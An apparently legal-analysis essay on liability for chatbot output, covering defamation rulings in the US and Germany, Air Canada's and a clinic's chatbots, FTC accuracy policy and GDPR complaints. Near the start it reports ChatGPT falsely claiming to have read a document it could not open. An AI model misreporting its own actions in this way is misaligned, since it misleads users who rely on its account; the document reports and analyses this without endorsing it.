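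Eugene Volokh made a related objection in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an article on AI companies' liability published well before the *Walters* ruling. He argued that a newspaper can't escape liability for accusing a named person of a crime by adding that the report might be mistaken, and that a standing notice on the front page would help it even less. Defamation law has long covered statements that plainly might be false, including rumours that the speaker identifies as rumours. Volokh also observed that AI companies promote their products as reliable enough for serious work, which gives users a reason to believe the output.

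His comparison is persuasive about what the words mean but less complete about how people use chatbots, because newspapers don't tell readers to check every story, and a chatbot user can at least ask follow-up questions. ChatGPT also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link, which was more useful than a general warning. If it had stopped there, OpenAI would have had an excellent defence. But it then claimed to have read the document, and Riehl testified that he found this claim more convincing than the earlier refusal.

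Readers more easily forget a warning when the output is detailed. A false accusation that comes with a case number, a named plaintiff and the text of a complaint looks like something copied from a court file. As with the opinions in *Omnicare*, the precision suggests that someone has done research. The output in *Walters* did contain some "contradictions and other red flags", as OpenAI's expert said. However, Riehl recognised several of them because he sat on the foundation's board and knew who its treasurer was, and a stranger would have found them much harder to spot.

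AEI (2025), a think tank, defended the outcome in *Walters* as sound public policy because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors. It also thought that a newspaper repeating ChatGPT's falsehood should be easier to sue than ChatGPT's maker, which makes sense because the newspaper has time to check. But the incentives to warn and to reduce errors come from different parts of Cason's decision. Reducing errors helps a developer under her ruling on fault, while her ruling on "actual facts" depends heavily on warnings. If a warning alone were enough, a developer that halved its error rate would gain no further protection under that part of the decision.

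Warnings may also lose their effect as chatbots improve. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that as people come to trust AI and stop checking it, courts will find it harder to assume that users don't take its answers as fact. In 2023 Riehl used a standalone program that couldn't look anything up. An AI Overview in 2026 appears at the top of a search page with links beside it, and many people read it for a quick fact.

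Experiments give both sides some support. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed 419 people answers that were accurate, slightly wrong or badly wrong, and warned some of them about possible inaccuracies. The warning made people better at spotting the hallucinations but did not significantly change how truthful they thought the accurate answers were. If the warning had persuaded people that the answers weren't factual claims, those ratings should have fallen too. Participants could also draw on general knowledge, which wouldn't help anyone judge an accusation against a local roofer.

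People seem to rely less on a chatbot's answer when the answer itself expresses doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of uncertainty, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, although some still followed its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

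For Calder & Pike, the equivalent would be a chatbot writing, "I couldn't open the court record, so I can't confirm that this firm was accused of fraud." That sentence is much closer to the cautious statements in OpenAI's precedents than a disclaimer below the text box is. It might still fall short under *Milkovich* if the rest of the answer implied that the chatbot had found other evidence of a crime.

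## German courts on AI-generated statements about others

American judges have mostly put off deciding whether readers take an AI-generated sentence as a statement of fact. German judges can't easily do so, because they begin by classifying each disputed sentence as fact or opinion. Courts in Hamburg, Munich and Aachen have held that AI-generated accusations can be factual claims and that the company offering the AI is legally responsible for them. The Munich ruling, the most detailed, also covers sentences the court classified as opinion.

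### Fact and opinion in German law

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, set out the German test in a case about Google's AI Overviews. The court first works out what a sentence means to an unbiased and sensible reader, given its wording and context. It doesn't matter what the speaker intended or how the person concerned understood the sentence.

A factual claim (*Tatsachenbehauptung*) describes past or present events or conditions, and evidence can show whether it is true. An opinion (*Meinungsäußerung*) is marked by the speaker's own stance towards the subject. Readers can agree or disagree with it, but nobody can prove it false.

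Many sentences mix fact and opinion. "Calder & Pike charges pensioners shameful prices" combines a factual claim about the roofer's prices with a judgment of them. If a court can't separate the two without distorting the meaning, and the judgment dominates, the whole sentence counts as opinion. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court wants judges to read "opinion" broadly in these cases, so that critics don't lose protection because of one factual element. But a word that sounds like a judgment can count as a factual claim if it makes readers think of specific events. This is close to the American idea of an implied-fact opinion.

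The Munich judges also quoted a November 2025 Constitutional Court decision that is relevant to hedged answers. A conclusion that the average reader can recognise as conjecture is normally an opinion, provided it still reads as someone's assessment. "It is 70% likely that Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs it never makes" might qualify as an opinion, though a court could doubt that a percentage alone reads as someone's assessment.

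After classifying the sentence, the court weighs the speaker's freedom of expression against the rights of the person or company concerned. People generally have to tolerate true factual claims, however damaging, but not untrue ones. The law protects opinions more broadly, even unreasonable ones, so a critic can call something a crime even if the legal analysis is poor. Unlike an American court, a German court can still ban a pure opinion if the other side's rights outweigh the speaker's. The speaker's freedom of expression counts for much more when the opinion rests on true facts than when it has no factual basis.

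### The Munich ruling, sentence by sentence

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices and often seen as a scam. It connected the shop with two other companies and with subscription traps, listed "characteristics of the alleged scam", and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Another search six days later produced a similar text. The first source cited in both texts was a law firm's article that was about a different business and did not mention the publisher.

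The publisher and a subsidiary emailed a complaint to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A similar overview appeared on February 10, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On May 28 the court granted most of the injunction the publishers had requested.

| Statement about the publishers | Classification | Injunction |
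|---|---|---|
| They are known for dubious practices or scams, or there are signs of these | Opinion | Granted |
| They are connected with the other named companies | Fact | Granted |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Granted |
| The parent company sends bills based on phone calls that never happened | Fact | Granted |
| They demand payment from customers who have paid, keep changing names, withhold paid content and can't be reached | Fact | Granted |
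| They work with a debt collector | Fact | Refused |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | None, because the court did not find it in the overviews | Refused |

The "known for" sentence is partly factual, since it implies that a fairly large group of people have heard of the practices. But "dubious" is a judgment, and the court treated the whole sentence as opinion. That opinion rested mainly on the alleged connection with the other companies. A sworn statement, which PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* attributes to the German book trade association, denied any connection. Google offered no real evidence against it, and none of the linked pages supported the claim. The accusation also concerned the publishers' core business, so their rights outweighed Google's.

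The Munich judges distinguished this from a March 2026 case in which Germany's highest civil court had allowed a critical rating that gave no reasons. The overview did give reasons, and they were false. A developer could conclude that its model is safer if it criticises without giving reasons. American law encourages the opposite by favouring speakers who disclose the basis for what they say.

The supposed connection was also a factual claim, and the same sworn statement was enough to refute it. The sentence asserting this invented connection was therefore unlawful as a false statement of fact, and the opinion based on it was unlawful too.

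It is less clear why the "subscription traps" sentence counts as opinion. According to the overview, customers ended up in paid subscriptions without realising it, which evidence could prove or disprove. Classifying the sentence as opinion made little difference here, because the negative customer reviews Google produced were about poor service and badly handled orders, not accidental subscriptions.

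The burden of proof decided the outcome for the statements about repeated demands for payment, name changes, withheld content and unanswered enquiries. German courts borrow a rule from criminal defamation law under which the speaker must show that a reputation-damaging factual claim is true. Google pointed to the reviews and to forum posts about unjustified payment reminders and missing deliveries. The court held that unverified complaints from unknown users were not enough, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. Some of the complaints may have been accurate, and in most American cases the publishers would have had to prove them false.

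The court considered the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector to be factual. The publishers bore the burden of proof because the court didn't think the claim damaged a business's reputation enough to shift the burden to Google. Their sworn statement didn't mention the debt collector, so the court refused that part of the injunction without deciding whether the claim was true.

The court rejected the last item, holding that its wording appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. A German court can ban an unstated claim only if the claim is factual and the text forces readers to conclude it. Otherwise speakers would have to anticipate and deny every possible inference. The rule is sensible, but the finding is puzzling because the first overview, which LG München I reproduced in its judgment, ends by warning readers about a "known scheme" that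 sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts.

One overview referred to an "alleged" scam, and the other only to "indications" of scams. This cautious wording did not protect Google. Under German law, such wording can help turn a factual claim into an opinion, but any factual basis given for the opinion must still be true.

### Why the court attributed the text to Google

German law lets people seek an injunction against a *Störer*, or "interferer", who has contributed to a violation of their rights. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that an ordinary search engine is only an indirect interferer, and is liable once someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Google argued that it was an indirect interferer because AI Overviews merely display other people's information automatically, and that the publishers' complaints had not pointed to an obvious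 violation.

The court held that Google was a direct interferer. The overview answered the question in its own words, starting with "Yes", and arranged the material under headings that appeared in none of the sources. More important to the judges, it made claims that no linked page contained. Google had chosen to offer the AI and alone could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result. As a result, Google also lost the protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's content.

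The court thought that neither of the two arguments for treating search engines leniently applied to AI overviews. The first is that people need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without overviews because the links are still there. The second is that a search engine can't investigate claims on millions of websites whose authors it doesn't know, but to check an overview, Google only has to compare it with the pages it came from. The court distinguished the earlier autocomplete ruling because an overview gives an answer rather than a suggested search.

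The judges also worried that victims would have nobody to sue. The law firm that wrote the cited article had not accused the publishers of anything. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a false claim that took some investigation to disprove could stay online. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because these publishers had complained twice.

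This concern is much weaker when an overview accurately repeats a newspaper's false accusation, since the victim can sue the newspaper. Google might still be liable, however. The court held that Google had adopted even the claims that may have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them.

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view of the same product. A perfume company objected to AI Overviews and to answers in Google's AI Mode, a chat-like search feature, that listed cheap imitations of its perfumes. The Berlin judges thought a reasonably attentive user would see the text as a summary of search results, not as Google's own content. They also thought third-party publications determined the content and Google did not steer it.

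These descriptions are hard to reconcile with the Munich ruling, though the legal questions were different. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google had "used" the perfume brands in its own commercial communication, which is a requirement of EU trade mark law. The perfume company also wanted to stop the brand names appearing whatever the source, so its case didn't depend on the AI having invented anything.

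A court in Aachen agreed with the Munich court in September. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), AI Mode had attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to a doctor who had left his post at a university hospital. All of these concerned another former professor. The court classified the statements as factual claims and banned them less than four weeks after the doctor learned of them.

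Google had refused to act on two complaints from the doctor. The judges remarked that if Google had put his objections to its own AI, the AI would have concluded that the statements were false. That may be true, but asking the AI would be a poor way to handle complaints, because a model that readily agrees with whoever is complaining might also agree with a fraudster who wants a real conviction removed. Comparing the text with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is a better test.

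### Why the links did not protect Google

At the Munich hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links beside an overview. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research.

The court relied on German press law, which protects people from false headlines. Many people see only the front page of a newspaper, so a publisher can be liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. Courts have applied the same rule to short teasers on websites. The court reasoned that an AI Overview is also complete in itself, and that this one contained no indication that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links before believing it.

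Checking the links would not work very well anyway. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that 91% of the AI Overviews it tested were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. A reader who rejected every unsupported overview would therefore reject more than half of the correct ones.

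The ruling doesn't directly contradict *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia judge relied partly on ChatGPT's repeated warnings. The Munich court saw no warning in the overview, so it didn't have to decide what effect one would have had. Its reasoning about headlines suggests that a general notice elsewhere on the page would not have helped much. A sentence in the overview such as "none of these sources mentions this publisher" would have differed from such a notice because it would have changed the overview's meaning.

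### An opinion that expresses no conviction

When the court weighed the "known for" sentence, it also considered who, if anyone, held the opinion. It accepted that Google, although a foreign company, can in principle rely on the constitutional right to free expression. But it gave that right less weight because an AI had generated the opinion (paragraph 63). The sentence was the result of an algorithm and did not express a conviction that anyone had formed. In the court's view, Google also offers AI search mainly as a business and only secondarily, if at all, to take part in public debate.

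The court classified two software-generated statements as opinions but gave them less protection than a person's opinions would receive. This reduced protection probably didn't decide the case, because the opinion's main factual basis was false.

The discount could matter in a closer case. Suppose a chatbot calls Calder & Pike's work "an embarrassment to the trade" because of three accurate reports of leaking roofs. A human critic who wrote this would have a good chance of winning in Germany. A court that followed paragraph 63 would still have to consider the accurate reports, but it would give less weight to the chatbot company's side from the start. Whether the court was right to apply the discount depends on whether a model's output can be anyone's opinion.

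### Grok and Campact

The Hamburg decision came eight months before the Munich one and is much shorter. On August 6, 2025, the X account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. One was Campact, a campaigning association, which according to Grok received a high share of its money from the federal government. The reply named a television news programme and parliamentary reports as its sources. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that private donations fund it.

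In its order of September 23, LG Hamburg (2025) treated the funding claim as a factual claim. Because the claim was damaging in context, xAI had the burden of showing that it was true. xAI had an opportunity to respond on this point but offered nothing, so the court treated the claim as untrue.

The judges rejected the idea that AI authorship keeps users from reading Grok's posts as factual claims. They thought users were more likely to give the posts particular weight, because Grok described its statements as based on facts. A developer that trains or instructs its chatbot to call itself factual would therefore find it harder to argue in court that nobody should take the chatbot's statements literally. The court also held that xAI, which operates the account, had adopted the posts by presenting them there.

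This decision is useful evidence of how German judges read chatbot output, but nobody had argued the other side in depth. The court decided without an oral hearing and gave its reasons on the AI question in three short paragraphs. When heise later asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, the chatbot correctly answered no.

### What an interim injunction decides

The Hamburg, Munich and Aachen decisions are all interim injunctions, which German courts can issue quickly to stop harm before a full trial. Claimants need less proof than at trial, and a sworn statement may be enough. The Munich court's findings that claims were untrue apply only to those proceedings. It did not have to find that Google had been careless, and it awarded no damages. The order forbids Google to repeat the statements and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

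The court rejected Google's argument that an injunction was unnecessary because the texts had already disappeared. Newer overviews warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, but Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and the old claims could return because the wording of overviews varies.

On June 12, 2026, Google announced that it would appeal. It said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews work (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin ruling (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December. German law doesn't allow injunction cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice, so the court's first case on generated text may be an unfair competition case from Hamm, which Vetrugno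 mentions.

The German and American results therefore differ less than they appear to. Mark Walters's failure to show fault or damages in Georgia would not have prevented an injunction in Germany, although he would have needed to show at least negligence to get compensation. Before a full trial, American courts rarely order anyone to stop publishing something.

The comparison is fairer on how to interpret the words. The Georgia judge asked what one well-informed journalist could reasonably have believed after several warnings, while the German judges asked what an ordinary reader would understand from the text. Under the German approach, an accusation against Calder & Pike would mean the same thing whether the property manager reading it was a chatbot expert or had never used one.

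## Chatbot statements to customers, and what regulators require

Mark Walters and the Munich publishers complained about what software had told other people about them. Customers misled by a company's own chatbot rely on misrepresentation or consumer law. These disputes have rarely been about whether a statement was fact or opinion, because a company's records can usually show what its refund policy is or what qualifications its staff have. The companies have argued instead that the chatbot's words weren't theirs, or that customers should have checked them.

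### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduced rate within a week. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

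Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though people often attribute it to the airline. The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a human, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff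 tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all of it.

He also rejected the argument about the link, because the airline hadn't explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. The Munich court later took a similar view of the links beside Google's AI Overviews.

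The finding of carelessness has weaker support. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers seems to have inferred a lack of care from the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page. Walters lost in Georgia partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and Moffatt had none either. But an airline can fairly easily compare its chatbot's answers with its own refund policy, while OpenAI can't check every sentence that ChatGPT might generate about every person. Another airline might do better by producing its test records or a relevant contract term. Air Canada mentioned such a term but never gave the tribunal a copy.

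Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and his own calculation of the bereavement fares with taxes. Two addition errors in the decision seem to have cost Moffatt $20. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so the award didn't really recreate what would have happened without the false answer, and in practice it came close to making Air Canada honour the chatbot's offer.

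The airline might still have been liable if the chatbot had worded its answer as an opinion. "I think you can apply afterwards" would still have come from the party that wrote the rule. The hotel sellers who praised their "most desirable tenant" were in a similar position, because they knew whether he paid his rent. "I'm not sure whether you can apply afterwards, so check before you book" would have given Moffatt a reason not to rely on the answer.

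### The clinic's invented specialists

Two doctors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, run the German company Aesthetify, which offers Botox, laser and other beauty treatments. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered to book an appointment. It also called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments" in reply to further questions. Neither doctor has a specialist qualification, and the last two titles don't exist in Germany.

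After a consumer association sent a warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it reconfigured with an instruction to answer questions about specialist status neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". Aesthetify admitted the error but refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat it, so the association sued under Germany's unfair competition law.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on May 12, 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25). According to the law firm Härting (2026), the court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct because the company was responsible for the chatbot and had enough influence over it. Aesthetify objected that the chatbot worked largely autonomously, but the judges replied that the company could give it specific instructions, as the repair had shown.

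Using the repair this way is a little uncomfortable, because it turns a company's quick correction into evidence against it. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging defendants from making them. Aesthetify would probably have lost anyway, since it chose to put the chatbot on its website and patients were obviously likely to ask about qualifications.

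Aesthetify also argued that the texts it had supplied to the chatbot contained no mistake about the doctors. This argument failed, just as accurate search statistics had not settled the German autocomplete case in Google's favour. Finally, the company argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles. The court knew of no such general experience. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more because they consider machines less prone to error, but it cited no studies for this. More persuasively, it added that a company that expected customers to distrust its chatbot would hardly have used one to talk to them.

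German patients understand a specialist to be a doctor who has completed recognised training and passed an exam. Because evidence can show whether someone has done this, nobody had to decide whether the titles were opinions. If the chatbot had called the doctors "artists with a needle", Aesthetify could have argued that this was puffery.

The association did not need to find a patient who had believed the chatbot, because a misleading statement breaks the law if it is likely to affect consumers' decisions. It got an injunction and €260 for the cost of its warning letter, but no damages. The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a leading question.

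The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) said the case was still on appeal in mid-June, and the higher court does not appear to have ruled by early December. DLA Piper thinks that *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling may start a trend of courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That describes the Hamm ruling better than *Moffatt*, since Rivers required carelessness. DLA Piper also notes that a 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

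### Search engines describing other people's products

Google has had more success against complaints about what its summaries told prospective customers. In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court (case 2-06 O 271/25) refused a doctors' association an injunction against Google over an AI Overview about penis-lengthening surgery. The association argued under antitrust law that Google was using its market power to obstruct the association's members. The court accepted that a dominant search engine could break that law by giving users false information, but found that this overview was not false when read as a whole.

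The perfume company that lost its trade mark case in Berlin in June 2026 had also sued under unfair competition law, the law that Aesthetify broke. LG Berlin II rejected this claim because the perfume company and Google don't compete. Google earned nothing from the links to cheap imitations in its AI summaries, had no contract with the sellers to promote them there, and at most increased their sales as a side effect. Google also sold advertisements that appeared above some of the summaries, but the court treated those separately. The perfume company had not shown that the AI favoured Google's advertisers.

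A consumer association doesn't have to be a competitor to sue, so Aesthetify could not have used this defence. Aesthetify's chatbot also described the company's own doctors and tried to book appointments with them, while Google's summary described perfumes that other companies sold. The contractor-finding website in the Calder & Pike example falls somewhere between the two. Its commissions would give a court more reason to treat a misleading recommendation as the website's own sales talk.

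### Claims about how accurate a model is

When a company advertises its chatbot as "99% accurate", a person at the company chose and approved those words, so the company can't blame the software for them. It doesn't matter whether software can hold an opinion. The company should have measurements to support the number.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would either disclose what they meant and how it had calculated them or have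 an independent auditor check them.

A rate that low is hard to prove. If reviewers found no severe hallucinations in 300,000 randomly chosen summaries, Pieces could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. With 3,000 clean summaries, it could rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as "severe". A summary that lists a drug the patient never took might be harmless or fatal, and a company that grades its own errors has an incentive to call most of them minor. The duty to disclose the definition is therefore probably more useful to a hospital than the rate itself.

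The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought similar cases. In 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance. Another 2025 order ended a case against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The FTC treats an objective claim about a product as implying that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. Misrepresentation law similarly expects an expert to have a fair basis for an opinion. Saying "we believe our detector is 98% accurate" would therefore not have helped Workado much if it had never run a suitable test.

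The FTC has become more cautious about holding a company responsible for what customers produce with its tool. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate detailed customer reviews from very little input. The FTC had accused Rytr in its complaint of giving people the means to deceive others with fake reviews. When they set the order aside, the commissioners thought that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

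### "Truthful outputs" and the FTC's 2026 proposal

An executive order of December 2025 told the FTC to explain, within 90 days, when federal deception law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The idea is that a company can't obey both a state law that makes its model less truthful and a federal law against deceiving consumers. When the two conflict in this way, federal law overrides state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state has since revised.

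The FTC published its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, more than three months late. The statement would apply the ban on deceptive practices to companies that market AI. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the draft quotes AI companies' marketing to show that they have presented their products as giving the most reliable answer they can. The FTC argues that a company breaks that promise if it steers its model away from that answer towards an objective it hasn't disclosed.

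Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the FTC's earlier AI work mostly concerned deceptive claims about what a product could do. The draft policy statement connects those claims to the product's outputs. An output can help show that the company's advertising was false, even if nobody treats it as the company's own statement.

Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the FTC's concern in the draft is deliberate and undisclosed changes, so hallucinations would not automatically break the law. If the contractor-finding website's chatbot mistakenly accused Calder & Pike of insurance fraud, the mistake alone would not be enough. The website would have a serious problem if it had quietly trained the chatbot to recommend roofers who pay the highest commission. The theory might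 also cover a developer that knowingly trained its chatbot to sound more certain than its own tests justified, though the FTC's announcement is mostly about ideology.

The case against state laws is the weakest part of the draft. In a press release, the FTC (2026) says that Colorado appears to be coercing companies into altering their models' outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives, and argues that federal law overrides such a law to the extent of any conflict. But BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that the draft emphasises disclosure and doesn't ban steering outright. If disclosure is enough, a company could comply with both state and federal law by following the state law and telling its users that it had done so. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with federal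 law too.

"Truthful" is also an awkward word for a prediction. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants from one district a 30% chance of default, and a state rule against bias makes the lender lower the figure to 20%. The change makes the model more accurate if 20% of those applicants go on to default, but less accurate if 30% do. Nobody can tell which from the original output, and anyone who calls that output "truthful" is assuming it was right. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) made the related objection that AI models are not inherently unbiased and that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build these systems and what "accurate" means for them.

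Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would be guidance, not a binding rule. A court would still have to decide whether a particular company had deceived its users and whether federal law preempted a particular state law.

### Accuracy under EU data protection law

European data protection law gives people a right to accurate personal data, whether or not an error appeared in advertising, was relied on or harmed their reputation. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so even a wrong date of birth can break this rule, though it would rarely support a defamation claim.

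The law can still apply to a statement labelled as an opinion. In a 2017 case about an Irish exam candidate, Peter Nowak, the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on his script were personal data about him. It also held that accuracy depends on what the data are for. Nowak could not demand that his wrong answers be corrected, because the script was meant to show what he knew on the day. The UK guidance on recording AI inferences as guesses follows similar logic, since a file can accurately record that a system made a guess.

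Whether a chatbot's answer is inaccurate therefore depends largely on its purpose. An invented birthday is inaccurate if the answer is meant to inform, but it works as well as a real one if the purpose is only to produce plausible text. A developer that promotes its chatbot as a source of information would struggle to argue that its answers are only meant to be plausible.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested this with two complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* describes the complaint as covering both the inaccurate data and the inability to access the personal information that the algorithm processes. By noyb's account, OpenAI answered that it could block information about the complainant but could not correct the date. A language model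 has no birthday field that someone can edit, as a conventional database does.

The other complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a much worse error. ChatGPT told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill the third and gone to prison. The story included his full name and accurate details of his life. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune (further train) its model to stop it from producing inaccurate results. Deleting one conversation would not stop the model from generating the story again, and further training might reduce the risk without removing it.

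OpenAI could argue that an invented story isn't data about the man. Jansen suggests in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. Readers will presumably take a murder as fiction if someone asked for a horror story about a neighbour, but not if the man asked ChatGPT who he is. American courts ask a similar question in defamation cases, and developers have the same reason to point to their disclaimers here.

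In May 2024, a joint taskforce of European regulators on ChatGPT gave some indication of how they view that argument. It reported that users were likely to take ChatGPT's outputs about people as factually accurate, whether or not they were. It thought that warning users about unreliable output helped transparency but was not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. These were only "preliminary views", as the Cross-Border Data Forum stresses, and the taskforce did not specify what would be enough.

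Both complaints are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024 and the GDPR generally gives the lead to the regulator where a company has its main European base. Neither has led to a decision. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the group's cases, still showed the Austrian complaint as pending two years and five months after filing, and the Norwegian one after a year and eight months. The Data Protection Commission (2025) has recorded an amicable settlement of another complaint against OpenAI, lodged with the Dutch regulator in October 2023. Such settlements end a dispute without a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

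## Whether a model's output can be anyone's opinion

Air Canada and the German clinic were responsible for what their chatbots told customers, though presumably nobody at either company had believed or even seen the answers beforehand. That hardly mattered, because the answers were statements of fact. It matters more when a company defends a chatbot's sentence as an opinion, since an opinion is normally something somebody thinks. The Munich court gave less weight to an AI-generated opinion because it expressed nobody's conviction.

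The full argument against treating such sentences as opinions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An opinion expresses a belief that the speaker holds.
2. The developer holds no belief about the particular sentence, which no employee wrote or read.
3. Whatever happens inside the model is not the belief of a person whom the law recognises.
4. So there is no opinion for the law to protect.

### Does an opinion need a believer?

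In American defamation law, whether a statement counts as opinion mostly doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. Under *Milkovich*, a judge asks how a reasonable reader would take the words and whether evidence could prove them false. A columnist who privately admires the mayor but calls him ignorant to please an editor has still written something that nobody can disprove. Likewise, "Calder & Pike's roofs are ugly" doesn't become provable because software wrote it. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson add in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that free speech law still protects a devil's advocate, who may believe none of what he argues.

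Belief matters more in the English honest opinion defence, which depends on it, and under *Omnicare*, which treats every opinion as affirming that the speaker holds it. Taken literally, the *Omnicare* rule would make every "I think" from a chatbot false. "I think Calder & Pike is licensed" would mislead the property manager even if the roofer had a licence, because nobody thought it. That can't be right, because she takes "I think" to mean that the answer is uncertain and that something supports it. She presumably doesn't imagine that an employee has formed a view of a local roofer.

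### Does the developer have a view?

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) makes the best case that a model's outputs do not express its developers' views. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a crop pest, and Salib doubts that any engineer at OpenAI knows anything about them. Claude told Salib that its favourite Beatle was Paul, though its developers might all prefer George. That difference would not be a malfunction, because the developers set out to build a system that could discuss anything. Salib compares an output that happens to match the developers' views to a stopped watch showing the right time.

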